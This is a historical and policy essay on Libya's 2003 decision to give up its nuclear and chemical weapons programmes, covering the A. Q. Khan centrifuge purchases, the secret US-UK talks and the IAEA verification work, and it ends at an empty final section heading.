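# Libya's 2003 renunciation of weapons of mass destruction and what it shows about verified restraint

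## What Libya had built and how close it was to a bomb

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and let outsiders verify that it had done so. The announcement followed nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. In making it, Libya also admitted that it had spent two decades violating its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

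Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya since 1969, when he led a military group that overthrew King Idris. His government nationalised foreign oil holdings, backed armed groups abroad and fell out with the United States, which bombed Libya in 1986. UN sanctions followed the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. Gaddafi wanted a nuclear weapon almost from the start. *They Will Laugh at Us*, political scientist Reid Pauly's study of how outside pressure worked on Libya, attributes this to Arab nationalist prestige and Israel's arsenal. Gaddafi recalled in 2004 that "all that was important was to build the bomb." At first he tried to buy one. Libyan envoys approached China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, and all three refused. Libya also put between $100 million and $500 million into Pakistan's nuclear programme during the 1970s in return for "full access"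 to it, but seems to have got only some staff training.

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Libya signed in 1968, under King Idris, and ratified in 1975 because the Soviet Union made ratification a condition of supplying a research reactor. Its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, took effect in July 1980. From then on Libya had to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. It could still enrich uranium, as long as it did not do so in secret or for a weapon.

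A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a running reactor, and chemists then have to separate it out. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. A nuclear explosive needs at least 20 per cent and ideally more than 90, according to exportcontrols.info's *What is a Gas Centrifuge?*. In a gas centrifuge, a rotor full of uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) spins at high speed inside a vacuum casing. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers connect many of them into a cascade, where each stage passes its enriched gas to the next.

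Most of what outsiders know about Libya's nuclear efforts comes from IAEA reports that share the title *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. The most detailed are the reports of May and August 2004 and the overview of September 2008.

### Uranium, but no way to turn it into gas

Libya did little work on plutonium. Between 1984 and 1990 its scientists irradiated several dozen gram-sized pieces of uranium in the Soviet-built reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli, and separated tiny amounts of plutonium from at least two of them. Libya also obtained detailed designs for a pilot plant that would have recovered about 10 kg of plutonium a year. It never built the plant, nor did it manage to buy the type of power reactor that would have supplied the spent fuel.

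The uranium effort was much larger. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, from Niger. Accounts of how much it concealed differ, partly because of confusion over units. *Libya Nuclear Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, subtracts the 1,000 tonnes that Libya declared from the total and counts the other 1,263 as hidden. But the IAEA gives the 1,000 tonnes as the weight of the uranium, not of the yellowcake. The 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake contained 1,587 tonnes of uranium. Libya reported the 1,000 tonnes that arrived after July 1980 and had no duty to report the 587 that arrived earlier. The imports were suspicious because Libya had no visible use for so much yellowcake, but it broke no rule by leaving part of it undeclared.

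Yellowcake must be converted into UF6 gas before centrifuges can enrich it, and Libya never had a plant that could do this. It acquired a basic plant design from a Belgian company in 1982 but did not build it. In 1984 it ordered a modular conversion facility from Japan, which arrived without instructions for assembly or operation. (Two IAEA reports date the arrival to 1986, but in August 2004 the agency wrote that most of the equipment came in 1994.) Libya kept the modules in storage until 1998, then assembled most of them and ran some tests without uranium in early 2002. Even in full working order, the facility could have made only uranium metal and uranium tetrafluoride, which is one step short of UF6. Libya had ordered a section for making UF6, but the supplier did not deliver it. In 1995 Libyan scientists asked for equipment that could make 15 to 30 tonnes of UF6 a year, but they did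 not get that either.

### Three rounds with A. Q. Khan

Libya's own centrifuge work began in the early 1980s under a foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm. When the expert left in 1992, the team had not produced a working centrifuge.

The alternative was to buy from A. Q. Khan, the engineer who had built Pakistan's enrichment programme using designs he took from Europe in the 1970s. Khan later turned his purchasing network into an export business. He met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered centrifuge technology. Libya told the IAEA that it declined because it lacked the people and industry; in Pauly's account, Khan declined, for much the same reason. More meetings between 1989 and 1991 led to an agreement, and Libya received drawings and some components for the L-1, the IAEA's name for an older type of centrifuge with an aluminium rotor. Libyan officials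 thought the information was poor value for money. The UN then imposed an embargo in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

Libya went back to the network in 1995, and this time hardware arrived. In 1997 it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges, surplus from Pakistan, and parts for another 200, except the rotors and magnets. By October 2000 its engineers had run a single machine successfully. They then began installing three cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines, in a hall at Al Hashan. In April 2002 Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons and packed it away.

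The IAEA has given conflicting accounts of whether any of the cascades was complete. In February 2004 it described the nine-machine cascade as complete, and NTI repeats this, but in 2008 the IAEA wrote that none of the three was complete. The difference matters little, because the three cascades together called for 92 machines and Libya had received only 20 whole ones, too few for the 64-machine cascade. Libya said no uranium went into any of the cascades.

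The big order was for the L-2, a faster design with a steel rotor. Two samples came in September 2000. Libya then asked for 5,000 machines and later doubled the number. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, date the order to the late 1990s instead, and add that one of the two samples lacked the coating that protects the metal from corrosive UF6. They call the Libyan contract the network's most ambitious sale. Khan and his partners undertook to supply:

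- a complete centrifuge plant, ready to run, with technical help afterwards
- a machine shop, code-named Workshop 1001, in which Libya could make more centrifuges
- UF6, and the means of producing it
- designs for a nuclear weapon

Each L-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. The network had the parts made outside Pakistan and shipped most of them through Dubai. The IAEA later listed suppliers in 13 countries, including Switzerland, Malaysia, South Africa and Japan.

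L-2 centrifuge parts began arriving in quantity in December 2002. A year later Libya had a large stock of them, and those that inspectors examined were still in unopened boxes. The stock included no rotors, the spinning part that a centrifuge needs to work. Much of the other equipment for the plant never arrived, some of it because Western governments had the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, diverted in October 2003. Libya had also discussed buying 20 tonnes of UF6 gas from the network but received only about 2 tonnes, in three cylinders.

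The weapon drawings reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002. They described an implosion device, apparently a warhead that China had tested on a missile in 1966, and Albright and Hinderstein report that Libya had 95 to 97 per cent of the drawings. The device weighed about 500 kg and was too big for Libya's Scud missiles. Libya said it had never acted on the documents or even assessed whether they were genuine. The IAEA found this "surprising" in a country putting so much effort into enrichment. Libyan officials said they had nobody competent to judge the designs and would have had to ask the supplier for help. Four years later the IAEA concluded that Libya could neither design nor manufacture the components of a weapon, and had found no sign that anyone had tried.

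### What 10,000 machines could have made

If the network had delivered everything and all of it had worked, Libya could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for more than ten weapons a year, by Albright and Hinderstein's estimate. They put the capacity of 10,000 of these machines at roughly 50,000 separative work units (SWU, the measure of enrichment effort) a year, or 5 SWU each. They estimate that one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes 200 SWU, so the machines could have produced about 250 kg a year.

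The plant would also have needed about 80 tonnes of UF6 gas a year, and Libya had 2 tonnes. Natural uranium contains 0.71 per cent uranium-235. If the product contains 90 per cent and the waste 0.3 per cent, each kilogram of product requires (90 − 0.3) / (0.71 − 0.3) kilograms of natural uranium, or about 220. Making 250 kg of product a year would therefore take some 55 tonnes of uranium, which is the amount in 80 tonnes of UF6. Libya had enough yellowcake for almost thirty years, but it did not have the conversion plant needed to turn it into UF6.

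By the same calculation, NTI's estimate that Libya received enough UF6 for a single weapon looks doubtful. Two tonnes of the gas contain about 1.35 tonnes of uranium, which would yield roughly 6 kg of weapon-grade material. Albright and Hinderstein's numbers imply that one weapon could require up to 25 kg.

Libya's actual output of enriched uranium was zero.

### A plan or a programme

People drew opposite conclusions from this record. Just after the announcement, American officials described the programme as "much further advanced" than they had expected. In 2005 a US commission on weapons intelligence called Libya "an inept bungler, the court jester" among the states that wanted the bomb.

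The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006 and wrote the history *Unclear Physics*, is closer to the commission's view. She concludes that Libya "never even got close" to a bomb, and in her book she calls the project more a plan than a programme. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, blames the Libyan state. She argues that dictators who rule through personal loyalty weaken institutions that might threaten them, and then cannot plan, run and review a complicated technical project. Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s. The results were often farcical. Scientists did not turn up for work, and the regime could hardly fire them because it had so few. Technicians left expensive equipment in its packaging for fear that the unreliable electricity supply would ruin it,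 and sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Soviet reactor.

She had been less dismissive in her earlier paper for Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich's *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (2013), where she described the programme as "rapidly approaching the operational stage" and stressed how quickly a black market can change what a weak country is able to do. Albright and Hinderstein similarly thought that Libya could have been making significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade if the network had stayed hidden.

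How close Libya was to a bomb depends largely on whether a state that cannot build a centrifuge plant can buy one and run it. Some evidence suggests that Libya could have. The L-1 test in 2000 succeeded after a decade in which Libya's own designs had failed, and Khan's network was offering help after delivery. But the Japanese conversion plant had spent years in storage, and the network's courses for Libyan engineers covered welding, gas handling and machining, with no practice in assembling or operating a centrifuge. Engineers without that practice would have found it hard to start with ten thousand centrifuges. A bomb within a few years looks very unlikely on this evidence, although the programme was in better shape in 2003 than it had ever been.

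Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, who took part in the negotiations, and Matuq, who ran the programme in its last years, however, both told Braut-Hegghammer that it had been five years from the nuclear threshold when Libya gave it up. Her Wilson Center paper, *Giving Up on the Bomb*, calls that estimate "clearly unrealistic". Other officials told her that there had not been much of a programme and that Libya had got a lot for it. All of them spoke after the deal, when many felt cheated by it, and those who did had a reason to put a high value on what Libya had handed over. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011), Gaddafi was still saying in July 2009 that Libya had been close to making a weapon.

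Pauly does not defend the five-year figure and grants that Libya might never have worked out how to build a bomb. He says those who call the programme nuclear junk are answering a different question from his, which is why Gaddafi gave it up. The answer depends on what Gaddafi thought the programme was worth, and Pauly argues that he thought it was real and advancing. The best evidence is the spending, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Libya put hundreds of millions of dollars into the programme, ordered 10,000 centrifuges, and was still taking delivery of parts in 2003. It would not have needed to order that many if it had only wanted something to bargain away.

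Braut-Hegghammer's own account makes it more plausible that the belief was sincere. Gaddafi knew no nuclear science and his scientists passed on selective information, so he could have thought the work was going well when it was not. He did come to realise the problem, and his attempts to get round it had mixed results. In the Wilson Center essay, she accepts that if senior officials believed the five-year estimate, they also believed they were giving up a weapon within reach.

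## How the secret talks produced a deal, and why Gaddafi agreed

Gaddafi gave up the nuclear programme in 2003, but his officials had been hinting for more than a decade that he might. Pauly, drawing on Braut-Hegghammer's interviews in Tripoli, reports that Libya tried to offer up the programme to the United States before the UN imposed sanctions in 1992, but Washington showed no interest. The families of the Americans who died over Lockerbie opposed any contact, and the George H. W. Bush administration turned down a Libyan request for talks in 1992. Libyan officials concluded that the Americans wanted to overthrow the regime and that disarming would gain them nothing. Pauly thinks they were right about American aims, which had included Gaddafi's removal since the air strikes of 1986.

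By August 1998, Russia, the Arab League and Nelson Mandela were all pressing for a compromise over Lockerbie, and support for the UN sanctions was weakening. That month the United States and Britain changed their terms, proposing that a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands try the two Libyan suspects. The UN would suspend its sanctions as soon as the men arrived, but the separate American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Libya could now get some relief from sanctions by settling Lockerbie, whatever happened on weapons. Gaddafi still worried that one concession would lead to demands for his removal. He handed over the suspects in April 1999, only after the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, assured him in writing that the trial would not serve to undermine his regime.

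Secret talks with the Americans opened in Geneva a month later. Martin Indyk, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side, and Musa Kusa, a senior intelligence official close to Gaddafi, led the Libyan one. Accounts of what Libya offered differ. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*, cite Indyk's statement that Libya "officially conveyed" an offer to end its weapons programmes. Ronald Bruce St. John, who has written several books on Libya, describes a narrower offer, to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and open the relevant sites to inspectors. The Americans did not take up the offer, because they saw no urgent threat and wanted Lockerbie settled first. They suspended the talks in 2000 for fear of a leak during the presidential election.

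Kusa does not admit to a centrifuge programme in either account of the 1999 offer, though Libya was buying centrifuges at the time. Opponents of the Iraq war nevertheless later cited the offer as proof that Libya would have disarmed without the war.

The talks resumed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. William Burns, who now led them for the Americans, told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in regime change and found them "nervous about hidden agendas from us." In August 2002 a British minister raised the weapons programmes with Gaddafi in person. Tony Blair then got George W. Bush to confirm that a deal on weapons would bring normal relations, and wrote to Gaddafi to propose negotiations. Jentleson and Whytock say that Gaddafi replied favourably, but Pauly says that Blair was still waiting for an answer at the start of 2003.

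### Nine months of meetings

In March 2003, Saif al-Islam and Kusa told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons, and they asked the British to bring in the Americans. The fullest short account of what followed is *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017). William Tobey, who served on Bush's National Security Council staff, interviewed nine former American, British and IAEA officials and relied heavily on the memoir of George Tenet, then director of the CIA. Most of the story therefore comes from the side that got what it wanted. Nobody outside Libya knows what happened to the Libyan government's records after 2011.

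An MI6 officer carried the message to Washington on 20 March, the day the Iraq war began. A week later Bush and Blair met at Camp David to discuss Iraq, and agreed to have their intelligence services find out whether Libya was serious. Tenet chose Stephen Kappes, one of the two top officers in the CIA's clandestine service, and Mark Allen of MI6 worked alongside him. Kappes had no written negotiating instructions, but Bush told him that Libya could "return to the family of nations" if it disarmed completely and let others verify it.

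The early meetings went badly. In Geneva in mid-April, Kusa conceded that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed, but he wanted a "sign of good faith" before Libya acted and did not mention verification. Kappes replied that the United States would offer nothing without verification. Saif al-Islam also attended meetings in May and August, which made no further progress on these terms, but in August Kusa invited the two officers to meet Gaddafi.

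Gaddafi received them in Tripoli in early September, in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. Someone had warned Kappes on the drive over that the first fifteen minutes would be rough. Gaddafi raged at the West for nearly that long, then calmed down and said that he wanted to "clean the file." He denied having any banned weapons. He became angry again at the word "inspections" but allowed that technical experts might make "visits," though nobody set a date.

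### The *BBC China*

While Kusa and Kappes were talking, Libya was still taking deliveries from A. Q. Khan. The CIA knew this because it had informants inside Khan's network, including a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner. In Casablanca in February 2002, it had also recorded Khan discussing centrifuges with Matuq, the head of the Libyan programme. Tenet described the dilemma in his memoir. Seizing a shipment would show Khan that somebody was informing on him, and the CIA would lose its sources. The agency could learn more about the network by continuing to watch it, but the network would meanwhile go on selling.

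In the autumn of 2003 the CIA learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. The agency decided to act, and warned Tinner that Khan would probably suspect a mole.

Bush and Tenet went first to Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, and an appeal to non-proliferation was unlikely to turn Musharraf against him, so they presented the matter as treason. On 24 September, at the UN General Assembly in New York, Bush asked Musharraf to see Tenet the next morning. Tenet brought drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him, "A. Q. Khan is betraying your country." Musharraf thanked him and said he would take care of it.

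On 3 October, the ship docked at Taranto in southern Italy with German and Italian consent. Officials removed five forty-foot containers, which the manifest listed as "used machine parts", and found thousands of centrifuge components inside. They then let the ship continue to Libya.

John Bolton, the State Department's top arms control official, knew about the seizure but not the talks, and planned a press conference to celebrate the seizure. Robert Joseph, who handled counterproliferation at the White House, wanted to keep it quiet and use it as leverage. Bush and Blair agreed with Joseph, and Tenet stopped Bolton. On 7 October Allen went to Tripoli and showed Kusa the evidence. (Pauly's narrative also places Kappes at this meeting, but his list of meetings does not.) The Libyans answered that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. Within two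 weeks they let a team of American and British experts into the country.

The seizure also led to Khan's downfall. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, took stronger evidence to Musharraf on 6 October. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television to passing on nuclear technology. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, but the government kept him under house arrest. Associates of Khan were then arrested on three continents.

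American officials soon disagreed over whether the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) deserved credit for the seizure. Bush had launched the initiative in May 2003 to help states stop weapons-related cargo. Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, said in 2004 that it had "proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. Tenet wrote that catching the ship had "almost nothing to do with that program." Wade Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, sided with Tenet. So did John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*. By 2005 Rice was saying only that the PSI had "provided the framework for action", as Arms Control Wonk's *Did You Get That Memo?* (2005) noted. But an article under her name that August again called the seizure an early success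 of the initiative.

Tobey thinks the allies would almost certainly have stopped the ship without the PSI, but that it was almost certainly easier because Germany and Italy had already endorsed the PSI's principles. Kappes went further and told him that the PSI was the reason they could get the ship into port. Intelligence found the cargo, and two allied governments with authority over the ship and the port brought it in. Rice's original claim was too strong, though the PSI may have saved some days of diplomacy, which can matter when a ship is at sea.

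### From denial to announcement

The first technical visit ran from 19 to 29 October. The Libyan scientists did not know who the visitors were or who had authorized the visit, and some suspected that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. They cooperated a little more after the visitors packed their bags and threatened to leave. When the Libyans showed them one type of Scud missile, the visitors asked where the longer-range Scud Cs were. Libya eventually disclosed several dozen sites, including a secret production line for the Scud C, but still maintained that it wanted nuclear technology only to generate electricity.

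During the visit Gaddafi asked Kappes whether the United States would keep its word if he disarmed. Kappes told him that Bush was "a man of his word", and also very serious-minded if he felt someone had dishonoured it.

On 20 November, at a hotel in the Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a compact disc with the recording of Khan and Matuq. According to a Libyan transcript of the meeting that journalists later found, Kappes said that in other circumstances Secretary of State Colin Powell might have talked about such information at the UN, as he had about Iraq. Kappes also delivered a personal message from Bush expressing a "desire for friendship."

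The Libyans were far more open during the second visit, from 1 to 12 December. They admitted that the nuclear programme was for weapons, and showed the visitors the UF6 they had bought and the warhead designs. They also acknowledged 25 tons of mustard agent.

On 16 December the negotiators met at the Travellers Club in London to settle what Libya would say in public. The Americans and British insisted that it name its programmes and promise to dismantle them, because they wanted a decision that Gaddafi could not later reinterpret. The Libyans wanted to start with sanctions, and their three-paragraph draft did not mention that any banned weapons existed. After six hours they agreed to a specific statement about each category of weapon.

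American troops had captured Saddam Hussein three days earlier, and Gaddafi was hesitating. Libya suggested postponing the announcement and asked again for assurances about regime change. Blair spoke to Gaddafi by telephone for half an hour on 17 or 18 December (Tobey gives the 18th, and Pauly gives both dates). Gaddafi said he did not want to look as if he had surrendered to Washington, and he feared an American attack if he admitted to having the weapons. Blair promised that London and Washington would respond positively to a clear statement.

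Libya then sent two new drafts that presented the decision as compliance with treaties and avoided committing plainly to dismantle particular programmes. The Americans and British rejected both and sent back edits through the British embassy. On 19 December the foreign minister, Abdul Rahman Shalgham, read out the agreed text, and Gaddafi endorsed it in a single written sentence. Libya agreed to end its nuclear and chemical programmes, give up missiles able to carry 500 kg more than 300 km, and join the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the Arms Control Association, Libya also agreed to an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access, including to places where a state has declared no nuclear material.

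What Libya would get in return was much less definite. St. John describes an explicit bargain in which the United States would lift its sanctions, perhaps by the end of 2004, once it had verified the dismantling. Tobey says Bush promised nothing beyond a return to the community of nations. The Libyans had asked for a non-aggression pact and were told they had to disarm before anyone would guarantee anything. According to Braut-Hegghammer's Wilson Center essay, they never got a security guarantee, though the negotiators hinted at sales of military equipment, and it remains unclear exactly what the two sides thought they had agreed.

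### Fear of being next

Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, credited the Iraq war for the deal. During the 2004 election campaign, Cheney called the Libyan deal "one of the great by-products" of Iraq and Afghanistan, and often pointed out that it came five days after Saddam's capture.

Saddam Hussein's capture is the weakest part of this argument, because the Libyans had already revealed the warhead designs by then and the news made Gaddafi hesitate. The invasion of Iraq did not bring quick results either. The meetings between April and August achieved almost nothing, and centrifuge parts kept arriving.

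The threat of war is harder to dismiss altogether. Indyk (2004) argues in *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi's Hand* that Bush was looking for a new justification for the invasion after failing to find Saddam's weapons. Indyk had led the 1999 talks, so his reputation was at stake in this argument, as was Bush's. In Brookings' *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb*, Flynt Leverett, a former member of Bush's National Security Council staff, points out that Libya made its approach before the war started. But American troops were already massing, which could have been enough to frighten Gaddafi. He told *Le Figaro* in March 2003 that it would soon be clear whether Libya was a target too. Fear probably helps to explain why Libya came forward that month, but it doesn't explain Libya's offers in the 1990s or its six months of stalling after the approach.

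### Sanctions and a long diplomatic track

Indyk and Leverett see the deal as the end of a process that began years before the Iraq war. Libya had well-documented economic reasons to agree. It pumped about half as much oil in 2003 as at its peak in the 1970s. Much of its equipment was American, and the head of its national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had been searching junkyards for parts. Jentleson and Whytock report that in 1998 Gaddafi sided with officials who wanted foreign investment over those who wanted to keep defying the West.

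They think pressure succeeded because the United States asked for a change of policy, not regime change, matched its rewards to Libya's concessions, and made refusal look damaging. They do not claim that sanctions worked alone. Force was one of the possible consequences of refusal, though probably not the most important.

The timing makes it hard to explain the deal mainly by economic pain. Libya's oil revenue roughly doubled, from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year in 2000–2003, and the UN sanctions had been suspended since 1999. Libya was also spending heavily on centrifuges while it was supposedly trying to trade them away. Pauly argues that Gaddafi did both on purpose, exploring a deal while he kept building in case it fell through. That seems right, and it means that his wish for better relations, though real, was not enough to make him stop.

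### Little to lose

Gaddafi may also have agreed because his nuclear program did not work. Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center on the deal's twentieth anniversary, stresses that the program was mismanaged and that the regime gradually rethought its plans until nuclear weapons no longer had a place in them. Few of the centrifuges had ever run, so Gaddafi gave up little in practice.

But Gaddafi seems to have believed the programme had value, and it had looked worse in 1992 or 1999 than it did in 2003. If he had known it was worthless, he would also have had less reason to hide it from the American and British negotiators until November. The programme's weakness may have helped the officials who favoured a deal win the argument in Tripoli, but it does little to explain why they won it that winter.

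### Getting caught

The exposure of Libya's programme fits the events of the last three months better than any other explanation. In September Gaddafi denied having banned weapons. After the *BBC China* was seized, he let the experts in, and after the compact disc his officials admitted to a weapons programme. Official American and British inquiries both concluded that the seizure mattered a great deal. Tobey thinks the intelligence also convinced the Libyans that they could not finish the project even if they tried.

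The seizure of the ship cannot explain why Libya had approached MI6 seven months earlier. Nor does it explain why a government that had been caught would confess. Libya first responded to the seizure with an excuse, then claimed that the programme was peaceful. If Gaddafi expected the Americans to use a confession as grounds for war, confirming what they knew became more dangerous as they learned more. He expressed this fear to Shalgham in 2003: "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD."

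### Threats and assurance

Pauly builds his explanation on this fear. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it. Otherwise, it may as well keep its weapons. He calls this the assurance dilemma, and it gets worse as threats become more believable, because a state strong and willing enough to attack could also attack after the other side has disarmed. He does not apply it to the years before 1998, when the Americans wanted Gaddafi gone and so there was no bargain to make credible.

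His main evidence is that Libya did not give in when threats rose sharply. He argues that after September 2001 it enlarged the programme by paying Khan $100–200 million for the complete centrifuge plant. That timing is uncertain, because the sources disagree about when Libya placed the order, and it may have decided to expand before the attacks. But Libya certainly did not cancel. The government was frightened enough to pack away its existing centrifuges to hide them, yet it kept buying and went on to take delivery of the warhead designs.

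Pauly points to three things the Americans and British did to make their promises believable. They kept the Lockerbie dispute separate from the weapons talks, so Libya could settle one at a time. They kept out people who might have wrecked a deal, including Bolton and the Israeli government. (Before the first Geneva meeting, Kappes found the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak in the hotel breakfast room, and Allen ran to steer the Libyans to another floor.) They also showed Libya what they already knew, which made confessing less risky because it would reveal little new.

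Tobey gives other reasons for the secrecy: the need to avoid leaks, the need to be able to deny the talks if they failed, and the existing channel between the intelligence services. Gaddafi may still have found the secrecy reassuring, but that does not mean anyone intended it as a signal to him. The pattern of confessing only what the other side knew also has a simpler explanation, since people who have been caught often admit only what the evidence already shows. The pattern did not last. Once the experts were in Libya, they found more nuclear activity than their governments had expected.

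The best evidence for Pauly's argument is how Libya reacted to the handling of the ship. Bush and Blair could have announced the seizure and used it to build a case against Gaddafi, as Bolton would unwittingly have done. Saif al-Islam said afterwards that their discretion had persuaded his father that they were acting in good faith and not looking for a pretext to attack. The December phone call also supports Pauly's argument. Gaddafi had already revealed most of what he had, and the threat to him personally had just become more vivid, yet he asked for another promise. He also asked not to look beaten, so pride may account for part of the delay.

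Pauly's account covers more of the chronology than the others do, partly because he also accepts their points that sanctions hurt and that the threats were real. Its weak point is the assurance, which Pauly rates as "high" by December 2003 even though it consisted of a letter, a message, a telephone call and some careful behaviour. He admits that there is less direct evidence of how Tripoli received these signals than of how the Americans and British sent them. Gaddafi may have found them convincing, or he may have taken a chance because he thought he had no better options left.

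Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's hardest considerations was that, without the programme, Western powers might one day find it easier to support a popular uprising against him.

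## How the disarmament was checked, and what the checks missed

Libya had agreed to outside verification of its disarmament, but the announcement of 19 December did not settle who would lead it. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, led inspectors to four nuclear sites before the end of the month and described the programme as still at a "very nascent stage". After the trip he said that his agency wanted no American help. PBS NewsHour's *Coming Clean Background* quotes him as saying, "we have the mandate, and we intend to do it alone." American officials thought the programme was bigger than he had suggested and wanted to send American and British experts.

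The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over UN role in Libya* (2004) notes that the IAEA and the Americans had already fallen out over Iraq and Iran the previous year. They settled their dispute over the agency's role in Libya on 19 January 2004, when ElBaradei met John Bolton and the British official William Ehrman in Vienna. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Agreement reached on dismantling nuke program*, the IAEA would establish what Libya had, and American and British experts would then take the sensitive items out of the country. In an IAEA statement, ElBaradei called the removal "logistical activities".

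The removal began within a week, long before the IAEA had finished its work. This was possible because inspectors sealed some of the most important items before shipment, and everything that went to the United States remained available for the agency to examine again. For example, the agency finished sampling the largest cylinder of UF6 in June, months after it had left Libya.

### By air and by sea

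Donald Mahley, a State Department official, ran the removal in Libya. On the evening of 25 January, an American C-17 transport with its insignia painted over landed at a former US air base near Tripoli. Tobey (2014), in *A message from Tripoli, Part 4*, describes Americans, Britons and Libyans loading 17 pallets in just under five hours. The cargo weighed about 25 tonnes and included the UF6, weapons documents, guidance sets for five Scud C missiles, and some centrifuge rotors, presumably from the few machines that had reached Libya complete. The aircraft flew to Tennessee, where the US government stored the material at Oak Ridge. The warhead drawings also left Libya in January, under IAEA seal.

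The bulkier equipment went by ship in March. Mahley had eight days to load the ship, and in the first three the Libyans delivered only 10 of the 55 truckloads. He went to Musa Kusa late one evening and asked him whether he wanted to get this done. After midnight the Libyans closed the roads between the depots and the docks to civilian traffic, and the remaining truckloads arrived on time. The ship carried about 1,000 tonnes, including five Scud C missiles with their launchers, thousands of centrifuge parts and 38 tonnes of the special steel used for L-2 rotors. Tobey also lists the Japanese conversion plant as part of the cargo, though the IAEA wrote that the plant had left in January.

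That same month, another container of L-2 parts turned up in Libya. It had been on the *BBC China*, but the officials who searched the ship had overlooked it. According to the IAEA, Libya reported the container, which then left the country like the rest. Libya's report of parts that the search had missed is good evidence that it was cooperating in earnest.

Other centrifuge components that Libya had ordered were never found, and Libya said it had not received them. A State Department official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya* suggested that the suppliers had cheated Libya, the goods had gone back to the sender, or somebody else had them.

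The American and British teams spent the summer interviewing the people who had run the programmes. An American statement reposted by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, called this in some ways the hardest part of the work. In September 2004 Washington announced that its verification was "essentially complete".

### Testing a four-page confession

The IAEA's work took much longer. On 29 December 2003 Libya had given it a four-page "time line" of more than twenty years of secret nuclear activity, and the agency had to check that this account was correct and complete. Libya agreed to act from that day as if its Additional Protocol were in force, although it did not take effect until August 2006.

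Inspectors identified 12 locations connected with the nuclear programme. In January 2004 they visited 18 sites to look for work on weapons, including three of the 12, and in April they visited 11, one of which they had seen before. They went to missile factories, universities and technical institutes, choosing several of these based on Libya's declarations about its missiles. They also visited the Great Man-Made River, a huge irrigation project long rumoured to be connected with secret weapons, and found that it was used to carry water. Some of the sites had machine tools or laboratories that could have helped a weapons programme, but none had a production line for weapon components.

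The yellowcake Libya had declared was easy to check, although Libya first needed several months to rearrange the drums at Sabha, in the southern desert, so that inspectors could reach them. In July 2004, the IAEA counted 6,367 drums, the number Libya had declared. Inspectors measured 160 at random and took another 23 for weighing and laboratory analysis. If Libya had filled even 2 per cent of the drums with something else, a random check of 183 would have had a better than 97 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁸³). The count at Sabha could not rule out more drums elsewhere, so the agency relied on documents from the two companies that had produced the yellowcake, and their total matched Libya's.

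The centrifuges were harder to check. Libya said it had never enriched uranium, but swabs from its equipment picked up particles of low and highly enriched uranium. The Libyans said the particles had come with second-hand machines. This was plausible, because at least one of the L-1 casings had been in use in the supplier country until 1987, and most of the particles had levels of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors, similar to those found in that country. But the IAEA could not confirm the explanation without samples from the supplier. In May 2005 Pakistan handed over some centrifuge components, and analysis of them supported Libya's explanation.

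Other people's records and memories filled some of the gaps. In early 2007, members of the Khan network told the IAEA about dealings with Libya before 1995, including Khan's 1984 offer. Libya had left these out of its timeline and supplied the details only when asked. Former employees of a company that had acted as a middleman told the agency about Libya's interest in a heavy water plant and its detailed plans for separating plutonium. Libya then produced two boxes of microfiches. The numbers on the boxes suggested that others were missing, and the designs lacked some of the most sensitive parts. Inspectors traced engineers who had drawn the designs in 1986. The engineers had known that the work was secret and that the plants were for a hot, dry climate, but not who the customer was.

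### A breach without a penalty

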